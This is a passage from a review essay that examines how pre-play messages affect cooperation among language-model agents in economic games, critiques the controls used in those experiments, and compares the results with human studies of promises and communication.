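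The learned direction may also mostly represent a preference for A over B, since the cooperative and selfish sentences favor different actions in this game. Removing that preference could disrupt an agent's choices whether or not it had received a message. Like the replays, this experiment measured switching, not cooperation.

### Hidden messages and the knowledge that they are hidden

El Mir and colleagues varied how many messages each agent could see in their four-player Stag Hunt, and whether the agents knew about these limits. In a ring, each agent sees only its two neighbors' messages. In a star, the hub agent sees every message and the others see only the hub's. The table shows the share of rounds in which all four agents hunted the stag, with 20 five-round games per cell.

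| Visible words | Limits disclosed | Limits undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70% | 100% |
| Ring | 5% | 100% |
| Star | 0% | 80% |

Agents in the undisclosed ring didn't see the word sent by one of the other three players, yet they cooperated in every round. El Mir and colleagues conclude that missing information doesn't explain the collapse of cooperation in the disclosed versions. They suggest that agents who know some words are hidden start to treat the unseen players' intentions as a risk.

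But the prompts also differed in other ways. The prompts with disclosed limits included an instruction to consider what unseen players might have said and the question "Is it safe to cooperate?" The prompts with undisclosed limits omitted the number of players, presumably because an agent that knew there were four would notice a missing word. They also omitted hidden players' past actions from the history.

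The top row shows that such differences affect cooperation. Every agent could see every word in both versions, yet cooperation was 30 points higher in the undisclosed one. Cooperation reached 77% in the ordinary game, where all words were visible and the prompt didn't discuss visibility. The printed prompt for the ordinary game differs from the one for that undisclosed version only in stating the number of players. Leaving out that number may therefore have raised cooperation by 23 points, although each figure comes from 20 nearly identical runs of a single game.

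The main conclusion probably holds despite this problem. Moving from full visibility to a ring lowered cooperation by 65 points when the prompt stated the limits and didn't change it otherwise. The difference in the top row can't account for that contrast. The leading question still might, since a reminder about unseen players is more worrying when some players are unseen. Testing a prompt that stated the limits but left out the question about whether cooperation was safe would settle this.

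None of these games omitted messages, so they can't measure the effect of message content. But they show that a few sentences about a message channel can change cooperation by up to 95 points even when agents receive the same words. If a comparison adds both a channel and instructions for using it, much of the result could therefore come from the instructions.

### Messages that arrived too late

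The timing of Chupilkin's war game can also help separate the effect of reading messages from the effect of having a channel. Agents choose an action and write a public message in the same reply, so in the first period neither has read anything from the other.

| | No channel | With channel |
|---|---|---|
| Games played | 80 | 80 |
| Wars that began in period 1 | 51 | 33 |
| Games still at peace after period 1 | 29 | 47 |
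| Wars that began later | 1 | 1 |

Games with the channel had 18 fewer wars, but the whole difference arose in the first period, before agents had read any messages, so reading messages can't explain it. Messages might have helped keep the peace afterward, but games without a channel also stayed peaceful if they had no war in the first period, so there was almost no room for improvement.

Writing a message is also unlikely to explain the effect. The baseline prompt in the paper's annex already asks for an action, a message and private reasoning, although the software doesn't show the message to anyone else. The prompt lists the action first, so an agent that answers in that order chooses before writing its message.

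The remaining difference is that agents in the communication condition knew their messages would go into a shared log. Knowing this may have made the game seem more cooperative, or made agents more eager to reach later periods in which they could talk. Some may also have misunderstood the timing. GPT-5 Mini often wrote, "I will do DO_NOTHING this period. Will you do the same?" Its partner couldn't read that question until the period ended.

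Chupilkin attributes the drop in wars to agents using messages to build trust and a shared expectation of peace. The logs do contain such messages, but their timing rules them out as the cause. Researchers could test the messages more fairly by delivering them before the first action. To test the effect of announcing a channel, they could tell agents about a shared log and leave it empty.

### Controls borrowed from problem-solving agents

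Research on agents that answer questions together faces a similar problem, because an agent that reads another agent's reasoning also gets a second chance to think. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) address this in *Beyond Final Accuracy* by saving each agent's first answer and letting the agent revise that same answer under different conditions. In one condition, the agent reads another agent's message. In the control, it has the same chance to revise but receives no message.

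On a set of medical questions, the estimated accuracy of the small model Qwen3-4B rose from 69.3% to 70.9% when agents read another agent's full reasoning, and to 70.3% when they only tried again. More than half of the apparent benefit of communication therefore came from the second attempt.

Because both conditions start from the same saved answers, the researchers could also count changes in each direction. Among 720 revisions, reading the message gave a correct answer in 86 cases where trying again did not, and a wrong answer in 75 cases where trying again gave the correct one. The message influenced many answers, but these effects mostly cancelled out, leaving a net gain of 11 correct answers.

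In a game version, researchers would save an agent's tentative choice and the conversation up to that point. One copy of the agent would then read its partner's message, while another would only be asked to reconsider. Researchers could count how many choices moved toward cooperation and how many moved away.

*Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used two controls, messages that a helper agent had written for a different question and reordered answer options. It then calculated how many questions an ideal selector could get right by choosing the best of several attempts. After matching for the number of changed answers, the inputs without relevant content reproduced a median of 76% of the selector's gain from real communication. This shows that changing an agent's answers at random can look like useful communication on this measure. It doesn't show that 76% of the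 benefit of real messages is spurious, since no real system has such a selector.

The software could replace a partner's message with one that another agent wrote in a different game. Unlike statements about grass and the sky, these mismatched messages would keep the tone, length and vocabulary of real ones. But most messages in a Stag Hunt may say "stag", so a randomly chosen replacement would usually say "stag" too. The comparison would then show whether agents learn something about their particular partner, but not whether the word "stag" makes them cooperate.

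Researchers can avoid this by requiring the replacement to say something different. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) describes such a rule for one question-answering task: a swapped message must come from a question with a different answer. The experiment also includes blank messages, random ones and the agent's own. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) holds the task and evidence fixed and compares no message, the original message and one with the opposite conclusion. An incorrect message changed up to 32% of the answers that would otherwise have been correct. The equivalent in a game would be to change "stag" to "hare" and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged.

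Experiments also need a separate control for the effect of showing an agent its own earlier words. In *BOUNDARY_SYNC* (Liu, 2026), groups of GPT-4o agents repeatedly assessed gender stereotypes about jobs, without any particular text to judge. When agents saw the group's average judgment, their answers shifted 0.80 times as much as those of isolated agents. When irrelevant Wikipedia text replaced the average, the figure was 1.08, so extra text alone didn't make agents steadier. But the prompts with the group's average also repeated the agent's own earlier judgment, and no condition showed that earlier judgment alone. Liu therefore treats the measured effect as an upper bound on the influence of other agents.

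### A minimal design

A sound test of cheap talk needs at least five versions of the same game:

| Version | What the agent writes | What it reads before acting |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing | Nothing |
| Private note | A note that nobody else will see | Its own note |
| Dummy message | A message to its partner | Its own message and irrelevant text |
| Mismatched message | A message to its partner | Its own message and one from another game that names a different action |
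| Real message | A message to its partner | Its own message and its partner's |

The difference between the real and dummy versions estimates the effect of message content. Because agents may react badly to nonsense from a partner, researchers should also run the dummy version with the text labeled as unrelated and report both results. The difference between the real and mismatched versions shows whether agents respond to the action named in a message. The difference between the private note and silence measures the effects of extra reasoning, instructions and self-anchoring.

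The four versions in which agents write should use the same instructions, except for the sentence telling the agent who will read its text. Agents should receive messages before their first choice, and half of the games should swap the labels and order of the actions. The analysis should treat each game as one observation and report payoffs as well as cooperation.

Single-round games would be the best place to start. In a repeated game, a mismatched message can contradict what the partner has just done, and the Gemma and Granite results suggest that this contradiction alone affects play. Early differences can also grow as agents respond to each other. Repeated games could follow, with individual decisions replayed to separate a message's immediate effect from its effect on later rounds.

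No experiment covered so far includes all five versions. The table shows which parts of the design the main ones have.

| Experiment | No-message version | Dummy or random message | Message altered or reattributed | Measures cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madmoun and Lahlou, Stag Hunt | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Lorè and colleagues, full games | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Lorè and colleagues, replays | Current message only | Yes | Yes | No |
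| El Mir and colleagues, visibility | No | No | Some messages hidden | Yes |
| Chupilkin | Yes | No | No | Yes, as peace |
| *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| *When Numbers Start Talking* | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Among the experiments that measure cooperation, *When Numbers Start Talking* comes closest to isolating the message's effect, because it combines single-round games with random messages. But random numbers differ from sentences in more than their meaning, so they are a better control for numeric messages than for natural language.

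The public goods experiment in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* has a useful partial control because it changes only the type of communication. Average cooperation was 70% with private messages and 92% with public messages. Agents had a channel in both conditions, so its presence alone can't explain the difference. The difference could still come from how many messages each agent reads, or from the instructions about who can see them.

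Existing results from two studies could provide more evidence without new games. Lorè and colleagues recorded the probability of A for each version of each replayed prompt. Averaging those probabilities in the Prisoner's Dilemma would show whether the latest message made agents more cooperative as well as steadier. In Shi and colleagues' single-round games with assigned announcements, many prompts differ only in what the other players announced. Comparing a model's choices across those prompts would measure its response to the announcements directly, without a dummy message.

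## How do the results compare with people who talk before they play?

Researchers have known since the late 1950s that people cooperate more in social dilemmas when they can communicate. They also noticed early on that what people talk about might matter more than talking itself. In 1977, Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee compared groups that discussed the dilemma with groups that discussed something irrelevant, a control similar to the dummy messages used with language models. Discussing the dilemma sharply reduced defection, according to the review in *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026).

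### How much talking helps people

Meta-analyses combine many experiments by expressing each result as a standardized difference, *d*, which is the gap between two conditions divided by the typical spread within them. Sally's 1995 meta-analysis of experiments from 1958 to 1992 found that talking raised cooperation. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 effects, and *Institutions and Cooperation* (Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, 2025) combined 191 effects from 76 studies.

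The last column of the table converts each *d* into a rough cooperation rate with communication, assuming the rate without it is 50%. The conversion uses the standard approximation that the log odds of cooperating rise by 1.81*d*.

| Meta-analysis | Type of communication | *d* | Cooperation, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balliet | All | 1.01 | 86% |
| Balliet | Face-to-face discussion | 1.21 | 90% |
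| Balliet | Written messages | 0.46 | 70% |
| Jin and colleagues | All | 0.46 | 70% |

Language models have no faces or voices, so human experiments with written messages are the fairer comparison. By that standard, the rise in average cooperation in Lorè and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, from 59% to 82%, is unremarkable. The later meta-analysis may have found a smaller overall effect because newer experiments more often use typed chat.

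Human results also vary widely. Jin and colleagues estimate that the effect in a new study would usually fall between −0.69 and 1.62. If cooperation started at 50%, an effect in that range could lower it to as little as 22% or raise it to as much as 95%. A single experiment in which messages had little effect on models' cooperation, or even reduced it, would therefore not show that models differ from people.

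The effect depends on several features of the game. Balliet found that communication helped more in larger groups, and that it made no significant difference whether people talked only before a repeated game or also during it. Jin and colleagues found that it helped more when players' interests conflicted more. For a two-player dilemma, they measure this with the index

*K* = (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *S*),

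where *S* is the payoff for cooperating with a defector and the other letters have the same meaning as before. A higher *K* means less conflict. The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 has a *K* of 0.4. Across 37 studies, *d* was about 0.1 lower for each 0.1 rise in *K*.

This fits poorly with the standard theory, in which talk should help most where players' interests are closest. One explanation is that people already cooperate less in harsher dilemmas, so talk has more room to help. Another is that a promise matters most when the temptation to defect is strong. The meta-analysis covers only social dilemmas, so it provides no benchmark for the Stag Hunt. However, it includes public goods games in which the group must reach a threshold, which makes them more like coordination games. Communication was associated with a smaller gain in those games than in ordinary public goods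 games.

Talk can help people cooperate even when some members of the group take no part in it. In a public goods game run by Kitakaji, Hizen and Ohnuma (2025), only some members could communicate. People with prosocial preferences cooperated more whether or not they were among those talking, while more selfish people cooperated as long as they took part themselves. By contrast, cooperation almost disappeared among El Mir and colleagues' agents when their prompts told them that some words were hidden. The designs differ, since every agent in that experiment sent a word, but the human result suggests that partial communication does not inevitably cause such a collapse.

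### Promises in a chain of five people

*The Effects of Non-Binding Promises on Sequential Cooperation* (Casal, Mittone and Ploner, 2026) reports an experiment on promises to cooperate, run with 3,003 people in the United States. They played a five-player centipede game, in which players move in order and each chooses to take or pass. If player *i* takes, the game ends, that player gets 10*i* points and the others get 5 each. If all five pass, everyone gets 30. Each point was worth 5 pence.

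If everyone else passes, the first two players do best by passing too, and the third gets 30 points either way. The fourth gives up 10 points by passing, and the fifth gives up 20. A selfish fifth player will therefore take. A fourth player who foresees this will take 40 points rather than be left with 5. The same reasoning applies to each earlier player, so the first player takes 10.

In three of the four conditions, players two to five could send the player before them one of two messages, "I promise to Pass" or "I promise to Take". Each player saw the message from the next player before choosing. Sending a promise was compulsory in one of these conditions, optional in another, and optional with a 5-point deduction in the third.

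| Condition | Senders who promised to pass | Share who kept that promise | Players who passed | Chances of all five passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | – | – | 61% | 7.2% |
| Compulsory promise | 81% | 78% | 69% | 14.6% |
| Optional promise | 60% | 81% | 64% | 10.4% |
| Optional promise, 5-point fee | 27% | 82% | 60% | 7.6% |

Only compulsory promises raised cooperation significantly above the level without messages. An increase of 8 percentage points per player doubled the chance of completing the chain, because all five players have to pass.

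People who chose to make a promise were hardly more reliable than people who had to make one. The compulsory condition seems to have worked by getting more people to promise. If promises had only revealed who was already cooperative, making everyone promise should not have changed total cooperation. Casal and colleagues suggest that having to declare an intention made people uncomfortable acting against it, or signaled that they were expected to cooperate.

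The promise-keeping rates may be slightly too high because they cover only 450 of the 600 senders in each condition, probably players two to four. That would leave out the fifth player, who has the most to gain by breaking a promise.

Most of the language-model protocols resemble the compulsory condition, because every agent has to send a message. Agents that could stay silent might gain less from having a channel, as people did when messages were optional. In that condition, 29% of senders said nothing, and only 39% of them passed.

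### Why people keep their word

In their review, Anwar and Georgalos credit Kerr and Kaufman-Gilliland's 1994 paper with the view that discussion increases cooperation largely because people make commitments and then honor them. Casal and colleagues describe two accounts of why people honor these commitments.

One explanation for why people keep promises is that they feel guilty about letting someone down. A promise raises the other person's expectations, and someone who knows this feels worse about breaking it. Charness and Dufwenberg reported experimental evidence for this account in 2006. Vanberg argued in 2008 that people keep promises more because they made a commitment than because of what the other person expects.

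The centipede game shows how the accounts differ. Suppose the fifth player has promised to pass, and the fourth player has passed. If the fifth player then takes instead, that player earns 20 extra points and the fourth gets 5 instead of 30.

If people simply dislike breaking their word, the fifth player passes when that dislike is worth at least 20 points, regardless of what the fourth player expects. This dislike is the fixed penalty *k* from the theory of cheap talk.

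If the fifth player is motivated by guilt, the fourth player's expectations matter. Players who received a promise to pass thought it about 70% likely that the next player would pass. A fourth player who believes this expects 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 5 = 22.5 points, and gets 17.5 fewer than expected if the fifth player doesn't pass. The fifth player will pass if they count each point of that disappointment as a loss of at least 20/17.5, or 1.14, points of their own. After silence, players put the chance of a pass at about 43%, which lowers the disappointment to 10.75 points and raises the required weight to 1.86. A promise therefore makes passing more likely even for someone who attaches no value to honesty.

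An experimenter can separate guilt about disappointing a partner from the duty to keep one's word by changing the partner after the promise. If the new partner expects cooperation because a different person promised it, the player should feel as much guilt about defecting as before, but has made this partner no promise.

The same swap would be easy to run on language models, and it would help explain why they sometimes keep their announcements. A model might respond to signs that its partner is relying on it, or only to its own promise in the prompt. The second possibility is close to self-anchoring. Casal and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Schwartz, Spires and Young in which people's private commitments did not reliably raise cooperation. If a private note raised a model's cooperation as much as a message to its partner did, the model would be keeping its word for a different reason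 than people do.

### One conversation or many

In *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) had people play seven repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. In each round, a player earned 37 for defecting against a cooperator, 30 for mutual cooperation, 17 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector.

A simple calculation shows why one conversation might be enough with these payoffs. Suppose each player either follows the grim trigger strategy or always defects. Their expected totals over the whole game are

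- 150 for grim trigger against grim trigger;
- 68 for grim trigger against a constant defector;
- 105 for constant defection against grim trigger;
- 85 for constant defection against constant defection.

If a player thinks the partner will use grim trigger with probability *p*, using it too is at least as good as defecting when 150*p* + 68(1 − *p*) ≥ 105*p* + 85(1 − *p*), or when *p* is at least 17/62, about 27%. Repetition has turned the dilemma into a Stag Hunt, in which a little reassurance about the partner can be enough to make cooperation the better choice.

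The software in this experiment misreported each action 10% of the time and paid players according to the reports, so they needed somewhat more reassurance, and the threshold rises to 40%. Anwar and Georgalos recalculated the cooperation rates from the original data, using the games in which both players saw the same reports.

| Communication | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| One chat before the game | 79% |
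| A chat before every round | 90% |

The first chat added 53 percentage points and the later ones another 11. Anwar and Georgalos also cite two experiments in which a chat before play produced large gains. In one by Andres, cooperation rose by 48 or 57 points, depending on the payoff for cooperating with a defector. In the other, a four-player dilemma, initial cooperation rose from near zero to almost complete. But an experiment with structured promises among strangers found no increase, so free conversation may have an effect that a fixed menu of promises does not.

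Talking again during the game can help when players might mistake an accident for a betrayal. Dvorak and Fehrler conclude that talk before play is enough when players can monitor each other well, and that repeated talk matters when they can't be sure what happened. In most of the language-model games, players see accurate reports of every action, so they have no such accidents to explain.

### People who talk to a machine

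People often cooperate less with machines than with other people, a pattern psychologists call the machine penalty. Karpus and colleagues found in 2021 that people expected a machine to be as cooperative as a person, but exploited it more and felt less guilty about doing so. *When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had 30 people play 50 rounds each against what they were told was a human, a rule-based program and a language model. GPT-4 Turbo played all three roles, but the declared identity still had significant effects on most measures of cooperation. The players could not chat.

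Talk seems to increase people's cooperation with machines. In 2018, before today's chatbots, Crandall and colleagues found that letting a program send pre-written messages roughly doubled mutual cooperation with people, bringing it to about the level found between two people. More recently, Niszczota, Grzegorczyk and Pastukhov found that communication increased people's cooperation with language models in one-shot games.

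Anwar and Georgalos extended this to repeated games with free conversation. They recruited 234 participants at two British universities and used the same payoffs and continuation probability as Dvorak and Fehrler, but without misreported actions. Participants knew whether their partner was GPT-5.2 or another participant. Each person played seven games, and GPT-5.2 started every game with no memory of earlier ones. Participants earned £14.89 on average, including a £5 fee for taking part and their payment for one randomly chosen game.

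The table shows how often the participants themselves cooperated, except in the last row.

| | GPT-5.2, no chat | GPT-5.2, one chat | GPT-5.2, chat every round | Human, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 54 | 72 | 54 | 54 |
| All rounds | 48.9% | 84.1% | 84.7% | 76.3% |
| First round of each game | 57.7% | 91.5% | 88.9% | 82.8% |
| Later rounds | 46.2% | 81.8% | 83.4% | 74.3% |
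| Last three games | 54.8% | 84.0% | 82.9% | 80.0% |
| Rounds in which both players cooperated | 45.3% | 81.2% | 83.2% | 69.0% |

Chatting once raised cooperation by 35 points, and chatting before every round added less than one more point. The gain was already there in the first round, before either player had seen the other act. It shrank to 29 points in the last three games, because people who couldn't chat gradually cooperated more.

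GPT-5.2's behavior changed little between conditions. It opened with cooperation in at least 89% of games in each one, so the gain in cooperation came from the people. Without chat, a person was the first to defect in 64% of games. That fell to 22% with one chat and 30% with a chat every round.

Anwar and Georgalos suggest that later chats added nothing because GPT-5.2 was so predictable that there was little to repair. Accurate reporting of actions explains the result equally well. They didn't run a condition in which two people chatted only once, so they can't tell whether the partner or the accurate reporting made later chats unnecessary.

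When they could chat every round, people cooperated 8.4 points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person (*p* = 0.051), but only 3 points more in the last three games. This is good evidence against a large machine penalty once people can talk. It doesn't show that talking removed a penalty, because nobody played another person without chat. The gap in mutual cooperation is larger, at 14 points, partly because mutual cooperation also depends on the partner's choices, and GPT-5.2 defected less than people did.

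The two conditions in which people chatted with GPT-5.2 took place in Lancaster and the other two in Birmingham, so differences between students at the two universities may have affected the results. Such differences are very unlikely to explain a gain of 35 points, but they could explain a gap of 8.

The partner also seemed to affect people's strategies. Anwar and Georgalos estimate that 40% of people always cooperated with GPT-5.2 when they could chat every round, compared with 15% of those who played another person. Against a person, the most common strategy was tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move. However, tit-for-tat looks identical to always cooperating until someone defects, and only 16% of rounds in the GPT-5.2 games came after a defection.

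### What people and GPT-5.2 said to each other

When two people chatted, their messages in a round had a median length of two words, 45% included a commitment to an action, and none threatened punishment. People chatting with GPT-5.2 wrote more about payoffs and about whether they could trust its messages. The time limits may explain part of this difference, since people had 40 seconds to chat with each other and 120 seconds with GPT-5.2.

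GPT-5.2 said much more than the human speakers. Anwar and Georgalos report how often each kind of statement appeared overall and among the humans. Each chat paired one human with the model, so the model's rates can be found by subtraction.

| Content of the chat before the game | People | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| A commitment | 39% | 98% |
| A promise to cooperate if the partner does | 5% | 86% |
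| A threat to punish defection | 11% | 96% |
| Reasoning about payoffs | 32% | 78% |

These figures suggest that the gain may also have come from GPT-5.2 explaining the game, not only from its promises. People without chat took several games to learn that they did better by cooperating, and a partner that explains the payoffs and warns of retaliation could teach them this in three minutes. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving people GPT-5.2's account of the payoffs without any statement of what it will do.

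Anwar and Georgalos conclude that participants kept their promises to cooperate but carried out their threats only about half the time, based on rates of 94% to 98% for conditional promises and 50% for threats. These rates pool both speakers, and GPT-5.2 made nearly all of the statements, so the finding is mainly about the model. The figure for threats comes from 108 cases in the games with a chat every round. People made at most 14 threats in that condition, so at least 94 of the cases were GPT-5.2's, and it must have carried out between 43% and 57% of its own threats.

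GPT-5.2 also may not have been bluffing. The players could talk again between a defection and the next move, and an apology may have persuaded GPT-5.2 not to punish it. Without chat, it almost always punished a defection, for 2.4 rounds on average.

GPT-5.2 agents broke most of their announcements in some of Shi and colleagues' games, but when GPT-5.2 played with people in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, it stated a cooperative rule and mostly followed it. Part of the difference may come from the private planning stage in Shi and colleagues' games, the high chance of another round in Anwar and Georgalos's, or the human partner.

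### People beside pairs of models

The table lists the human results beside the model results. "No" in the last column means the designs differ too much to compare the numbers.

| | People with people | People with a model | Models with models | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | 26% to 79% in Dvorak and Fehrler | 49% to 84% in Anwar and Georgalos | 59% to 82% in Lorè and colleagues | Roughly: none had a known end, but payoffs, messages and stakes differed |
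| Gain in a one-shot dilemma | 61% to 69% with compulsory promises in Casal and colleagues | An increase in Niszczota and colleagues | Weaker than in the Stag Hunt in *When Numbers Start Talking* | No: three different games |
| Gain in a commons | Small in Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues | – | Large in the same experiment | Yes, but people had less room to improve |
| Promises kept | About 80% in Casal and colleagues' chain | 94% to 98% of conditional promises, nearly all GPT-5.2's | 30% in round 1 and 56% in round 10 in Shi and colleagues | No: different temptations and instructions |
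| Cooperation over rounds, with talk | 83% in first rounds, 74% later | 89% in first rounds, 83% later | 98% falling to 85% over five rounds in El Mir and colleagues | No: the last is a Stag Hunt |
| Talking every round instead of once | 11 points more with misreported actions | Less than 1 point more | Main experiments have messages every round | No: nothing to compare for models |
| Content | Short, with many commitments | More about payoffs and trust | Mostly "stag" in Madmoun and Lahlou | No: the rules for messages differ |

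The similar gains in the top row are the closest match, but they are not evidence of a common cause. In people, chatting before the game raises cooperation from the first round, which fits the idea that it changes what they expect. In Lorè and colleagues' games, much of the improvement may have come only from two models no longer alternating as they usually did.

Different stakes also make the results harder to compare. A person who kept a promise as the fifth player in the centipede game gave up a pound, whereas a model gives up only points, so human promise-keeping is easier to interpret.

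The human and model samples also represent different things. The 54 people who played GPT-5.2 without chat varied widely in how often they reached mutual cooperation, with a standard deviation of 36 percentage points. Their average is evidence about students like them. Running 54 games with one model is more like having one person play 54 times with no memory of the earlier games.

Assigned announcements have no counterpart in the human experiments covered here. Even in the compulsory condition, people chose whether to promise to pass or to take, so the rate at which models broke assigned announcements can't be compared with the roughly 20% rate at which people broke promises. For a fairer comparison, experimenters would tell people what they had supposedly promised, then see whether they felt bound by it.

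Running Anwar and Georgalos's design with GPT-5.2 on both sides, and with the same payoffs, chats and chance of another round, could close much of the gap. An earlier experiment by Kasberger and colleagues came close to a baseline for this. Two GPT-3.5 agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperated at high rates, but they barely responded to the chance of another round or to the reward for cooperating, both of which strongly affect people. A newer model might respond to both. If GPT-5.2 cooperated as reliably with a copy of itself as it did with people, messages could add little cooperation.
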